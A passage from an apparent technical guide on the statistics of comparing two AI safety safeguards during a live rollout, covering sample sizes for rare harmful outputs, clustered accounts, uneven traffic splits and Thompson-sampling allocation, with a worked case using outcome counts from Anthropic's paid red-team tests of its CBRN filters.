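$$e^{-(\mu_A+\mu_B)}\,\frac{\mu_A^{a}\,\mu_B^{b}}{a!\,b!}.$$

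The total $N=a+b$ also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean $\mu_A+\mu_B$. Dividing the first probability by the probability of that total leaves

$$\Pr(a \mid N)=\binom{N}{a}s^{a}(1-s)^{N-a},\qquad s=\frac{\mu_A}{\mu_A+\mu_B}.$$

So once the total is known, each harmful output independently comes from A with probability $s$, and the overall level of harm does not appear in the formula. *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, which covers the same problem in physics, credits the test to Przyborowski and Wilenski and quotes a remark that there is "no information on the ratio of rates from the total count". Pandey and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test at Azure to check whether a newly deployed feature has increased failures.

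If traffic is split equally, A's true share of the harmful outputs, $s$, is $s_0 = 1/2$ when the safeguards are equally good and $s_1 = 2/3$ when A lets through twice as much harm as B. With $N$ harmful outputs in total, A's observed share varies around $s$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/N}$.

A two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate declares A worse if its share is more than 1.96 standard deviations above $s_0$. For 80% power, that threshold has to lie 0.84 standard deviations below $s_1$. Setting the two expressions for the threshold equal gives

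$$s_0+1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{N}}=s_1-0.84\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{N}},$$

and solving for $N$ gives

$$N=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{s_0(1-s_0)}+0.84\sqrt{s_1(1-s_1)}\right)^2}{(s_1-s_0)^2}.$$

With $s_0=1/2$ and $s_1=2/3$, this comes to 68 harmful outputs. The two arms together average 1.5 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations, so the developer should expect to need about 455,000 conversations. This is slightly below the 470,000 given earlier because that calculation fixed the number of conversations and let the number of harmful outputs vary, whereas here the developer stops at the 68th harmful output.

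The formula slightly underestimates how many harmful outputs are needed, because they come in whole numbers. With 68 harmful outputs, the difference is significant in an exact test when one arm has at least 43, and the test's power is about 77%. With 72 harmful outputs and a threshold of 45, power rises to about 81%.

The number of harmful outputs needed depends only on the relative difference between the two safeguards' rates, while the rates themselves determine how much traffic it takes to find them. If both rates were 100 times lower, the developer would still need 68 harmful outputs, but finding them would take 45.5 million conversations. The size of the difference affects the traffic needed even more, as the table shows for a safeguard A that lets through 2 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations.

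| B's rate per 10,000 | A's rate relative to B's | Harmful outputs needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 3 times | 29 | 217,000 |
| 1.00 | 2 times | 68 | 455,000 |
| 1.33 | 1.5 times | 194 | 1.16 million |
| 1.60 | 1.25 times | 633 | 3.5 million |

Vaccine researchers plan trials in the same way. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* sets the main analysis of each vaccine at 150 cases of disease across the vaccine and control groups. This is meant to give a 90% chance of showing that the vaccine prevents more than 30% of cases if it really prevents 60%. The formula above also gives 150 with those values for $s_0$ and $s_1$, and with 1.28 in place of 0.84 for the higher power. The number of participants needed depends on the expected infection rate, and is 18,062 per group under one assumption about recruitment.

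This approach still works if the developer guesses the rates wrong. If A and B each let through half as much harm as expected, the test keeps its power, but the split has to run twice as long. The calculation assumes an equal split with a single test at the end. An uneven split changes both $s_0$ and $s_1$, and testing repeatedly during the split raises the false-positive rate unless the developer uses a stricter threshold.

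### When no harmful outputs appear

Early in a rollout, B may have handled a few thousand conversations without a harmful output. If its true rate is $\theta$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ conversations is $(1-\theta)^n$, or approximately $e^{-n\theta}$. This falls to 5% when $n\theta$ is about 3. So with no harmful outputs in $n$ conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives Sheahan and Carroll's figure of 3 per 100,000 for a sample of 100,000 chats.

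To show that B's rate of harmful outputs is below A's 2 per 10,000, the developer needs 15,000 conversations in B's arm with no harmful outputs. Even if B's true rate is 1 per 10,000, there is only a 22% chance of seeing none in that many conversations. Seeing none in 5,000 conversations only shows that B's rate is below 6 per 10,000, which is three times A's rate.

When software needs a rate above zero for its calculations, Williams and colleagues add half an event to the count and one unit to the total. For 5,000 clean conversations, this gives about 1 per 10,000, which happens to match B's true rate in the running example. But the estimate comes almost entirely from the added half event, so the developer shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

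The rule also assumes that the grader catches all the harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that graded automated agents in production and caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. In one setting it reported no defects. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a grader is uninformative about the true rate, which is slightly too strong if the developer knows the fraction $r$ of harm that the grader catches. The limit is then $3/(rn)$, so with $r=0.2$ the developer needs 75,000 clean conversations instead of 15,000. But the developer has to know $r$ for the kind of harm in question, and according to the paper, its figure applies to patterns of defects and not to individual responses.

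### When one account produces many harmful outputs

The coin-toss argument works only if each harmful output ends up in A's or B's arm independently of the others. It fails if the developer assigns whole accounts to arms, because one persistent attacker can then add a dozen harmful outputs to a single arm.

Let $m$ be the number of harmful outputs from an account that produces at least one. Grouping multiplies the variance of each arm's count by

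$$D=\frac{\text{average of } m^2}{\text{average of } m}.$$

Suppose nine out of ten such accounts produce one harmful output and the tenth produces 11. The average of $m$ is 2 and the average of $m^2$ is 13, so $D$ is 6.5. The developer needs 6.5 times as many harmful outputs, about 440 instead of 68, and nearly 3 million conversations. If the developer ignores the grouping and uses the ordinary test, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to more than 40%.

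Counting each offending account once greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The test then needs 68 offending accounts, which produce about 136 harmful outputs in roughly 910,000 conversations. This method is suitable for measuring how many people get harmful outputs from the system, but it ignores any effect B has on how many each person gets.

Assigning each conversation separately also removes most of the problem. If A and B are equally good, each of an attacker's 11 harmful conversations lands in a random arm, and the coin-toss argument still holds. But the same person then encounters both safeguards and can apply what they learn from one to the other.

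Pandey and colleagues tried their test on simulated failures that arrived in groups, and in one such case it performed better than it did on independent failures. They measured performance by the trade-off between missed differences and false alarms. A test can have a good trade-off even if its actual false-positive rate isn't the 5% it was set to, so the result gives little assurance to a developer who relies on that setting.

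The developer can estimate the margin of error without a formula by resampling whole accounts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses this method with 82 scientific papers instead of accounts. It draws 82 at random with replacement, keeps all the comparisons that belong to each, draws new values for the classifier's error rates, and recalculates the result. It repeats this 10,000 times to measure how much the result varies. If there are only a few offending accounts, the developer's estimated margin of error will be unreliable.

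### Anthropic's attack tests as a worked case

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares two safeguards using very few harmful events. Anthropic paid outside attackers to get past its filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older system, which had separate filters for inputs and outputs. They found 2 in 226,000 queries against the "exchange classifier", which reads each response together with the prompt. They found about 2.1 times as many vulnerabilities per query in the older system.

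The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, so $s_0$ isn't one half here. If the two systems were equally robust, it should have had about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities, and the chance of it having 2 or fewer would be about 25%. The 95% confidence interval runs from the exchange classifier being about twice as vulnerable to its being 19 times more robust. With an equal split, confirming the observed ratio with 80% power would take about 59 vulnerabilities, or about 2.1 million queries for each system.

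Two later systems also did well, with 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries and 1 in 198,000. Pooling all three newer systems gives 8 in 993,000, and the one-sided probability of a result at least that favourable falls to about 4.5%. This is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust than the old one, but it's still modest, partly because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the later systems.

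The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older one and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Anthropic's researchers doubt that this matters much, because earlier work found that the filter largely determines the whole system's robustness.

A more serious difficulty is that the queries aren't independent. An attacker may send thousands of variations on one idea, and a successful attack takes many hours of work. Attacks that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 self-reported hours against the older system, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100. The amount of evidence probably depends more on how many skilled attackers took part and how many hours they spent than on how many queries they sent.

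The query counts also depend partly on the filters. To exclude people who weren't really attacking, Anthropic counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter filter puts more users above 5%, which adds queries to the total and lowers the vulnerability rate even if the filter stops no more attacks. The developer can avoid this in a live split by counting every conversation assigned to each arm, whatever the safeguard did with it.

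## What an uneven split costs in power and saves in harm

Sending more traffic to the better safeguard prevents harm, but the test then needs more traffic overall. Both effects are easiest to see when the shares stay fixed for the whole test.

### Why the smaller arm limits precision

Let $w$ be B's share of $n$ conversations, so that B handles $wn$ of them and A handles $(1-w)n$. If the two harmful-output rates are close, a single conversation has roughly the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both arms, and the variance of the measured difference is

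$$\frac{\sigma^2}{wn}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-w)n}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,w(1-w)}.$$

To keep this constant, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $1/(w(1-w))$. An equal split has $w(1-w)=1/4$, so an uneven split needs

$$\frac{1}{4w(1-w)}$$

times as much traffic as an equal one. This comes to 1.04 times for a 60% share, 1.19 for 70%, 1.56 for 80% and 2.78 for 90%. Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2011), in *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?*, prove that the sample size needed for a given power follows the same rule as the two rates approach each other.

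Adding traffic to the larger arm does little to make the comparison more precise. If B handles 90,000 conversations and A handles 10,000, the comparison is only as precise as one with 36,000 conversations split equally. Even if the developer knew B's rate exactly, A's 10,000 conversations would only match an equal split of 40,000. In Anthropic's attack tests, where the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, the comparison needed about 35% more queries than an equal split would have needed for the same precision.

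### The price of a tilt in the running example

In the running example A's rate is twice B's, so the rule above is only approximate. The conditional test, which looks at the fraction of all harmful outputs that came from A, gives better figures. If the safeguards are equally good, A's expected fraction is simply its share of the traffic, $s_0=1-w$. If A lets through twice as much harm as B, the fraction is

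$$s_1=\frac{2(1-w)}{2-w}.$$

With 70% of the traffic going to B, $s_0$ is 0.30 and $s_1$ is 0.46. The test needs 67 harmful outputs, according to the sample-size formula used for the equal split. The two arms together now average 1.3 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations, so the test needs about 512,000 conversations. A handles 154,000 of them and lets through about 15 harmful outputs that B would have stopped.

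The table repeats this calculation for other shares, always at 80% power. Its last column gives the power if the developer stops after 455,000 conversations, the number the equal split needs.

| Share to B | Conversations needed | Harmful outputs in total | Extra harmful outputs | Power after 455,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.41 million | 268 | 127 | 25% |
| 30% | 573,000 | 97 | 40 | 69% |
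| 50% | 455,000 | 68 | 23 | 80% |
| 60% | 461,000 | 64 | 18 | 79% |
| 70% | 512,000 | 67 | 15 | 76% |
| 80% | 653,000 | 78 | 13 | 67% |
| 90% | 1.13 million | 124 | 11 | 49% |

Raising B's share of traffic from 50% to 60% avoids about 4 extra harmful outputs and lengthens the test by little more than 1%. Each further step avoids fewer and lengthens the test by more. Moving from 60% to 70% avoids 3 more but requires another 51,000 conversations, and moving from 80% to 90% avoids 2 more but requires another 478,000. At 100,000 conversations a day, the equal split takes four and a half days and the 90% split takes more than eleven.

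If the test is to keep its power, tilting the split cannot bring the number of extra harmful outputs much below 10, because the developer still has to see A fail often enough to show that it is worse. Even if B's rate were known exactly, this would take about 99,000 conversations on A. By the same formula, those conversations would include about 20 harmful outputs, 10 of which B would have prevented. An equal split leads to 23 extra harmful outputs, so tilting it can remove at most a little over half of them.

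The last column shows why some tilted designs look better than they are. If the developer runs the 90% split for only 455,000 conversations, it allows fewer than 5 extra harmful outputs, about 80% fewer than with the equal split, but would miss the difference between the mitigations about half the time. Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A historical note*, argue that failures should be compared only between designs with the same power, because enlarging the tilted trial to reach that power adds failures and can cancel the benefit.

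An uneven split prevents more harmful outputs when the safeguards are more alike. If B lets through 1.6 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations instead of 1, an equal split needs 3.5 million conversations and allows about 70 extra harmful outputs. Giving B 70% of the traffic reduces this to about 49 but makes the test 17% longer. However, the developer is least likely to know beforehand which safeguard to favour when the two are this similar.

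#### Favouring the wrong safeguard

If B gets only 10% of the traffic, the test allows 127 extra harmful outputs, compared with 23 under an equal split, because most users are on the worse safeguard and the test takes three times as long. Giving 90% of the traffic to one safeguard therefore avoids about a dozen extra harmful outputs if that safeguard is the better one, but adds more than a hundred if it is the worse one.

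The developer's confidence in B determines whether the gamble is worthwhile. Suppose the developer thinks B is better with probability $q$, and will run the test for as long as it takes to reach 80% power. Using the approximate rule for traffic, the number of extra harmful outputs is proportional to $1/w$ if B is better and to $1/(1-w)$ if A is. On average it is proportional to

$$\frac{q}{w}+\frac{1-q}{1-w}.$$

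This equals 2 for an equal split, whatever $q$ is, and also when $w=q$. So a developer who is 90% sure that B is better, and gives it a fixed 90% of the traffic, can expect as many extra harmful outputs as with an equal split, and will wait much longer for the answer.

The average is lowest when

$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

For a developer who is 90% sure, this gives B 75% of the traffic and lowers the expected number of extra harmful outputs from 23 to about 18. Robertson and colleagues describe an adaptive rule by Thall and Wathen that recalculates the share as results come in, and one version of it uses the same square root.

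Offline tests can give a rough value for $q$. In OpenAI's replay study, replay correctly forecast the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases, or 74%. If a developer trusted its own replay that much, the best fixed share for the safeguard that did better in replay would be about 63%. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a 2025 guide, notes that earlier results suggest fixed or fairly restricted allocation may be preferable when a trial has only two arms.

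### Total harm and extra harm

The best split depends on which of the table's two measures of harm is used. The number of extra harmful outputs keeps falling as B's share of traffic rises. The total number of harmful outputs is lowest when B gets about 62%, and at 90% it is nearly twice as high as with an equal split.

Total harm is the right measure if people would not use the system without the test. Suppose a developer is testing a new companion app with invited users and will keep it closed to everyone else until the test ends. Every additional conversation, even one assigned to the better safeguard, then creates a risk that the developer could have avoided. A longer test does more harm unless the uneven split lowers the average harm rate enough to offset the additional conversations.

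For a chatbot that is already public, extra harmful outputs are the right measure, because users will have their conversations whether or not a test is running and the developer decides only which safeguard handles them. The equal split ends after 455,000 conversations, with 68 harmful outputs. If everyone then moves to B, the next 676,000 conversations produce about 68 more, for a total of 136 over 1.13 million conversations. The 90% split produces 124 over the same number, about a dozen fewer, although its total for the test alone looks much worse.

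Zhu and colleagues give figures for a clinical trial in which one treatment succeeds in 20% of patients and the other in 35%. At 80% power, an equal split needs 219 patients, of whom 159 fail treatment on average. Giving two-thirds of the patients the better treatment raises these numbers to 240 and 168. The uneven split is worse by total failures because it adds 21 patients to the trial, and even the better treatment fails in 65% of patients. But it reduces the failures that the better treatment would have prevented from about 16 to about 12. If the added patients would have needed treatment anyway, the uneven split does less harm.

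Extra harm can also occur outside the test. A developer might put 20% of the chatbot's traffic into the test and leave the other 80% on A until there is a result. While an equal split collects its 455,000 conversations, another 1.82 million take place on A and produce 182 extra harmful outputs, eight times as many as the test itself. A 90% tilt towards B prevents a dozen harmful outputs inside the test, but the test takes longer, so the traffic outside it produces about 452 extra harmful outputs instead of 182. The quickest test therefore usually does the least harm, and the developer can reduce harm more by putting a larger share of traffic into the test than by tilting the split.

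### Splits derived from an explicit goal

Statisticians have worked out the best split for several goals by treating each one as a problem of cost. Suppose every conversation in A's arm costs $c_A$ and every conversation in B's costs $c_B$. The developer wants the cheapest test with a given precision, so the task is to minimise

$$c_A n_A+c_B n_B$$

while holding

$$\frac{h_A(1-h_A)}{n_A}+\frac{h_B(1-h_B)}{n_B}$$

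constant, where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the harmful-output rates. *Response-adaptive randomization* (2014) attributes a general form of this problem to Jennison and Turnbull's work of 2000.

One more conversation in A's arm lowers the variance by about $h_A(1-h_A)/n_A^2$. At the best split, the last unit of cost buys the same reduction in either arm, since otherwise the developer could move some traffic and get more precision for the same money. Setting the two reductions per unit of cost equal gives

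$$\frac{n_A}{n_B}=\sqrt{\frac{h_A(1-h_A)}{h_B(1-h_B)}}\,\sqrt{\frac{c_B}{c_A}}.$$

If every conversation counts the same, the second square root is 1 and the result is Neyman allocation, which gives A 59% of the conversations. This split shortens the test from about 471,000 conversations to 457,000. (These figures are for a test based on the simple difference between the two rates, which needs slightly more traffic than the conditional test.) Although the test is shorter, the number of extra harmful outputs rises from 23.5 to about 27, and the total rises from about 71 to 73.

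If the cost of a conversation is the chance that it ends in harm, then $c_A=h_A$ and $c_B=h_B$. William Rosenberger and colleagues solved this version in 2001 for clinical trials, where it gives the fewest failures at a fixed precision. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B}=\sqrt{\frac{1-h_A}{1-h_B}}.$$

The shares are proportional to the square roots of the success rates. For treatments that succeed in 20% and 35% of patients, the better one gets 57%. Two safeguards that each succeed in more than 99.9% of conversations have almost identical success rates, so B's share in the running example is 50.001%. The target split is almost equal when harm is rare because B's lower harm rate, which favors giving B more traffic, is almost exactly offset by A's noisier results, which favor giving A more.

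A developer who counts only extra harm sets $c_A=h_A-h_B$ and $c_B=0$. The formula then has no finite answer, because sending a larger share to B and running the test longer always reduces the extra harm. To get a usable split, the developer also has to count the test's length, for example by including the extra harm from conversations outside the test that stay on A until it ends. With four such conversations for every one in the test, $c_A$ is 5 and $c_B$ is 4 in units of one extra harmful output per 10,000 conversations, and the best split gives A 56%.

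### Why the best split depends on the test

All of these targets assume a test that estimates each arm's noise separately, known as the Wald test. For rare harm, its variance is close to

$$\frac{h_A}{n_A}+\frac{h_B}{n_B}.$$

The score test asks how much the results would vary if the two safeguards were equally good, and so uses a single rate pooled from both arms. Multiplying that pooled rate by $1/n_A+1/n_B$ gives

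$$\frac{n_Ah_A+n_Bh_B}{n_A+n_B}\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)=\frac{h_A}{n_B}+\frac{h_B}{n_A}.$$

The two expressions are the same except that the arm sizes are swapped. In the Wald test, a small arm for A loses a lot of power because A's higher rate is divided by A's arm size. The score test divides B's lower rate by A's arm size instead, so the direction of tilt that loses less power reverses.

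The conditional test behaves much like the score test because both set their thresholds under the assumption that the safeguards are equally good. The table shows how many times more traffic each test needs than it would with an equal split.

| Test | 90% to B | 70% to B | 70% to A | 90% to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald test | 3.5 | 1.35 | 1.03 | 2.0 |
| Conditional test | 2.5 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 3.1 |

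Giving B 70% of the traffic lengthens the experiment by about a third under the Wald test, but by an eighth under the conditional test. A developer who plans with one test and analyses the results with the other could therefore badly misjudge how much an uneven split lengthens the experiment.

*Revisiting Optimal Proportions for Binary Responses* (Pin, Villar and Rosenberger, 2025) rederives both targets for the score test. Its version of Neyman allocation is the mirror image of the original, so in the running example 59% of the traffic goes to B, the better safeguard. Under the conditional test, this split needs only about 0.6% more conversations than an equal one and reduces the extra harmful outputs from 23 to 19. It doesn't quite maximise power, because power also depends on how much the results vary when the safeguards differ. With both kinds of variation included, the conditional test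 needs the fewest conversations when about 54% of the traffic goes to B, but this is less than 1% fewer than with an equal split.

The second target, the fewest failures for a given precision of the score test, has no simple formula in general. When harm is rare, each safeguard gets a share of traffic proportional to the other safeguard's harmful-output rate, so both arms produce the same number of harmful outputs on average. In the running example, B would get two-thirds of the traffic. The conditional test would then need 488,000 conversations, 7% more than with an equal split, and allow 16 extra harmful outputs.

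#### False positives

Pin and colleagues changed the test because aiming at the older targets can produce many false positives. One of their examples uses the results of CALISTO, a trial of the drug Arixtra against placebo for clots in the surface veins of the leg. Bad outcomes were fairly rare, at 0.9% with the drug and 5.9% with placebo. Pin and colleagues simulated trials of 1,502 patients that began with only two patients in each arm and then split the rest according to the estimated target.

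With these rates, Neyman's formula gives the drug 29% of the patients, but in the simulations its average share was 13%. If an arm's first two patients both do well, its estimated variance is zero, and the formula assigns it almost no more patients. The Wald test then treats that arm's success rate as known exactly. When the simulated treatments were equally good, the test gave a false positive 95.9% of the time instead of 5%.

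This problem is even more likely with a safeguard, because harmful outputs are so rare that both arms would have an estimated noise of zero for some time. As soon as one arm recorded a harmful output, Neyman's formula would send all the traffic to that arm.

The new targets kept the false-positive rate below 5% in the CALISTO simulations. The mirrored Neyman target assigned 71% of patients to the drug and reduced the average number of bad outcomes from 51 to 35. The target for fewest failures assigned 83% to the drug and reduced the average to 26. These reductions are large, but the trial was so big relative to the difference between the treatments that every design had power close to 100%. The simulations therefore couldn't show how much an uneven split reduces power.

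A smaller example by Pin and colleagues, based on a cancer trial with 68 patients, does show a loss of power. The two treatments had two-year survival rates of 63.5% and 89.3%. Compared with an equal split, a design that aimed to minimize failures gave the better treatment to 69% of patients and added about 3 survivors on average, but power fell from 76.5% to about 61%. Part of this loss comes from a stricter test, with a false-positive rate of 4.2% instead of 5.8%. The exact numbers are a weak guide for a developer, because the trial is tiny and its failures are far more common than harmful outputs.

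#### Other definitions of the best split

Azriel and colleagues doubt that Neyman allocation maximises power even for the Wald test. The usual proof relies on a normal approximation, and they point out that when the difference is fixed and the sample is large, the chance of missing the difference is smaller than the approximation's own error. They look at the problem in two other ways. First, they let the difference shrink as the sample grows, so that it always stays hard to detect. An equal split is then the best choice at any underlying rate. Second, they hold the difference fixed and ask which split makes the chance of missing it shrink fastest. For rare harms with a ratio $r=h_A/h_B$, their answer gives A a share of approximately

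$$\frac{\ln\left(\frac{r-1}{\ln r}\right)}{\ln r}.$$

With $r=2$ this is 53%. In their exact calculations for trials of 500 subjects, the equal split usually had more power than Neyman allocation, but the differences were small. They conclude that adapting the shares isn't worthwhile if power is the only aim.

In *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2025) compared an equal split with an adaptive rule aimed at Neyman's shares. They used exact tests, which keep the false-positive rate below its limit without relying on a large sample, and their results were less uniform. The adaptive rule often had more power under a conditional exact test, which for an equal split is Fisher's test, but less power almost everywhere under an unconditional exact test, which allows for every possible total number of successes at once.

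When each design was given its own best test, Neyman allocation lost the most power at extreme success rates. With 250 patients and success rates of 1% and 5%, its power was about 10 percentage points lower, while its largest gain at that trial size was about 0.3 points. Swapping "success" and "failure" leaves Neyman's shares unchanged, so this is also the case closest to a comparison of rare harms. Some of the loss probably occurs because the adaptive rule has to estimate its target from very few events. A fixed 59% share would avoid that part of the loss.

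The best split also changes with the quantity that the developer wants to estimate. The documentation of Hmisc's *bpower*, part of a package for the statistical language R, describes a function that calculates separate optimal shares for the difference between two rates, their ratio, the log odds ratio and the power of the test. For rare harms, the variance of the logarithm of $h_A/h_B$ is about

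$$\frac{1}{n_Ah_A}+\frac{1}{n_Bh_B},$$

or one divided by the expected number of harmful outputs in each arm, added together. B's count is the smaller one in an equal split, so B needs more traffic, and the best share for it is again 59%. A developer who wants to report that B "halves the harm" should therefore favour B slightly, while one who wants to report how many harmful outputs B prevents per 10,000 conversations should favour A slightly.

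In the running example, the share of traffic sent to B that gives the best precision or power ranges from 41% to 59%, depending on the test and the quantity of interest. Under the conditional test, none of these splits needs more than 6% more traffic than an equal split. The choice among them affects harm far more, since sending 41% to B allows about 28 extra harmful outputs and sending 59% allows 19.

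## How the allocation rules work

Under an adaptive rule, the developer recalculates each safeguard's share of traffic as harmful outputs come in, instead of guessing in advance which safeguard deserves more. To see how the rules differ, suppose the running example has reached 10,000 conversations in each arm, with 3 harmful outputs in A's arm and 1 in B's. This is only weak evidence that B is better, because even if the safeguards were equally good, four harmful outputs would split at least this unevenly, in one direction or the other, five times in eight.

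### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling sets B's share of traffic to the probability that B is better. To calculate that probability, it starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the developer believes about each mitigation's harmful-output rate before the test. *A Burn-in(g) Question* (Tang, Baas and colleagues, 2025) uses the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

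Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of harmful outputs in the two arms, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of conversations. Bayes' rule turns the uniform prior into a $\text{Beta}(a+1,\,n_A-a+1)$ distribution for A's rate $h_A$, and a $\text{Beta}(b+1,\,n_B-b+1)$ distribution for B's rate $h_B$. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the densities of these distributions, B's new share is

$$\Pr(h_B<h_A)=\int_0^1\int_0^{h_A} f_A(h_A)\,f_B(h_B)\,dh_B\,dh_A.$$

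When harm is rare, the integral is almost exactly the chance of getting at least $b+1$ heads in $a+b+1$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $n_B/(n_A+n_B)$. For example, if A has produced 3 harmful outputs and B has produced 1, and the arms are the same size, this is the chance of getting at least two heads in five tosses of a fair coin. That chance is 26/32, so B's share rises from 50% to 81%.

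For each new conversation, software can draw one random rate from each distribution and use the safeguard with the lower draw. B then gets 81% of the traffic on average, and the software doesn't have to work out the probability.

Early on, a single harmful output shifts the shares a lot. If the arms are the same size and neither has let anything harmful through, the first harmful output raises B's share to 75% if it comes from A and lowers it to 25% if it comes from B. In the running example, the first one comes from B a third of the time. Even after 10,000 conversations in each arm, there is an 18% chance that B has recorded more harm than A, in which case the rule sends most of the traffic to A, the worse safeguard.

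The rule suits a developer who wants the least harm during the test. Robertson and colleagues note that it is asymptotically optimal for this purpose, which means roughly that no reasonable rule does better over a long enough run. They add that in small samples the case for it rests more on intuition than on mathematics. A test with 470,000 conversations and about 70 harmful outputs counts as a small sample because almost all the information comes from those harmful outputs.

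Thompson sampling is slow to identify the best option with high confidence. Russo (2016) explains in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* that once one option has a 95% probability of being best, the rule tries the others only about once in 20 draws, so it takes a long time to get from 95% to 99%. In his simulation of five options with success rates between 10% and 50%, Thompson sampling needed over 60% more measurements than his modified version to reach 95% confidence, and over 250% more to reach 99%.

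The problem is worse when harmful outputs are rare. When B receives 95% of traffic, A handles 5,000 of every 100,000 conversations and lets through one harmful output on average. When B receives 99%, A lets through an average of one harmful output per 500,000 total conversations, which is more conversations than an equal-split test needs in total.

### How the prior can mislead

The uniform prior implies an average harmful-output rate of 50% and only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is below 10 per 10,000, so it is less neutral than it seems. In effect, it adds one imaginary harmful output to each arm. This matters little when the arms are the same size, but otherwise it raises the estimated rate more in the smaller arm.

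Suppose A has handled 1,000 conversations without a harmful output, and B has handled 9,000 with one. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior still gives B 81% of the traffic. A's estimated rate is about 10 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations, which comes entirely from the imaginary harmful output that the prior adds, and B's is about 2.2. In this example the error favours the better safeguard, but B would get the same share from the same counts if it were the worse one.

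A prior that reflects how rare harm is solves this problem. A prior worth one harmful output in 10,000 conversations, $\text{Beta}(1,\,9{,}999)$, gives B 40% of traffic for the same record. The estimated rates are then 0.9 per 10,000 for A and 1.05 for B, which is reasonable given so little evidence. Another common choice, reducing the imaginary harmful output from one to one half, only partly solves the problem and gives B 60%.

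In a staged rollout, a new safeguard usually starts with little traffic, so the two arms often differ in size. Suppose B has handled 1,000 conversations with no harmful outputs, while A has handled 99,000 with 20. B's share is 19% under the uniform prior and 87% under the prior worth one harmful output in 10,000. The share depends almost entirely on the prior because B's record provides almost no evidence either way. A safeguard with A's observed rate of harmful outputs would also produce none in 1,000 conversations 82% of the time. A developer can check for this by calculating the share under two or three plausible priors, and should keep the split equal while the results differ this much.

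A uniform prior can even move the shares before any harm occurs. If neither arm has recorded a harmful output, B's share under Thompson sampling is exactly

$$\frac{n_B+1}{n_A+n_B+2}.$$

If the first conversation goes to B and ends harmlessly, B's share rises to two-thirds. If the second also goes to B and ends harmlessly, it rises to three-quarters. Whichever safeguard gets more traffic early on keeps getting more. If the developer updates the shares after every conversation, then after 1,000 harmless ones B's share is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. With the prior worth one harmful output in 10,000, B's share stays within a few tenths of a percentage point of 50%.

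The developer can also use a stronger prior. A prior worth 10 harmful outputs in 100,000 conversations has the same average rate, but it takes more evidence to overcome. If A has produced 3 harmful outputs and B has produced 1, the stronger prior gives B 66% of traffic instead of 81%. The prior's influence fades as real harmful outputs accumulate.

It is safer to use A's logs to choose one prior for both arms than to give A a separate, much stronger prior. If the developer bases A's prior on last month's record and gives B a vague one, the test partly compares B's current traffic with A's old traffic.

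### Tempering, burn-in and clipping

Statisticians have three common ways of making Thompson sampling less abrupt, and a developer can combine them.

Thall and Wathen's version tempers the probability. If $P$ is the probability that B is better, B's share becomes

$$\frac{P^c}{P^c+(1-P)^c}.$$

An exponent of $c=0$ gives an equal split, and $c=1$ gives ordinary Thompson sampling. Thall and Wathen suggest $c=1/2$, which replaces the odds in favour of B with their square root. For the record of 3 against 1, the odds fall from about 4.3 to 2.1, and B's share falls from 81% to 68%. If the probability that B is better is 99%, B gets 91% of the traffic, and A gets 9% instead of the 1% it would get under ordinary Thompson sampling.

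They also suggest letting the exponent grow during the test, as $c=i/(2n)$, where $i$ is the number of conversations so far and $n$ is the planned total. After 20,000 of 470,000 conversations, the exponent is only 0.02, so B gets 51% of traffic. The exponent reaches 1/2 at the end of the test. This version suits rare harm because it barely reacts to the first few harmful outputs. But tempering does not correct a bad prior. If A has no harmful outputs in 1,000 conversations and B has one in 9,000, a uniform prior with a fixed exponent of 1/2 still gives B 67% of traffic.

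In Tang and colleagues' version of a burn-in, each arm gets exactly the same number of patients before the shares start to adapt. Simple random assignment wouldn't guarantee this, so they suggest methods such as permuted blocks, which shuffle assignments within small groups containing equal numbers from each arm. With 10,000 or more conversations in each arm, the imbalance from simple random assignment is too small to matter. The equal arms also prevent the drift that a uniform prior can cause before any harm occurs.

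Medical rules of thumb for the length of a burn-in don't carry over to safeguards. Tang and colleagues cite a recommendation of 20 to 30 patients per arm, which they think may be too broad even for medicine. In the running example, 30 conversations per arm would produce 0.009 harmful outputs on average. It makes more sense to set the length by the number of harmful outputs. If the developer waits for ten harmful outputs, the burn-in lasts about 67,000 conversations and allows about 3 extra harmful outputs. By then, there is only about an 8% chance that B has had more harmful outputs than A.

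Clipping at 30% and 70% lowers B's allocation from 81% to 70%, so A handles at least 30,000 of every 100,000 conversations. A then lets through about 6 harmful outputs per 100,000 total conversations, which is enough to continue comparing the two mitigations.

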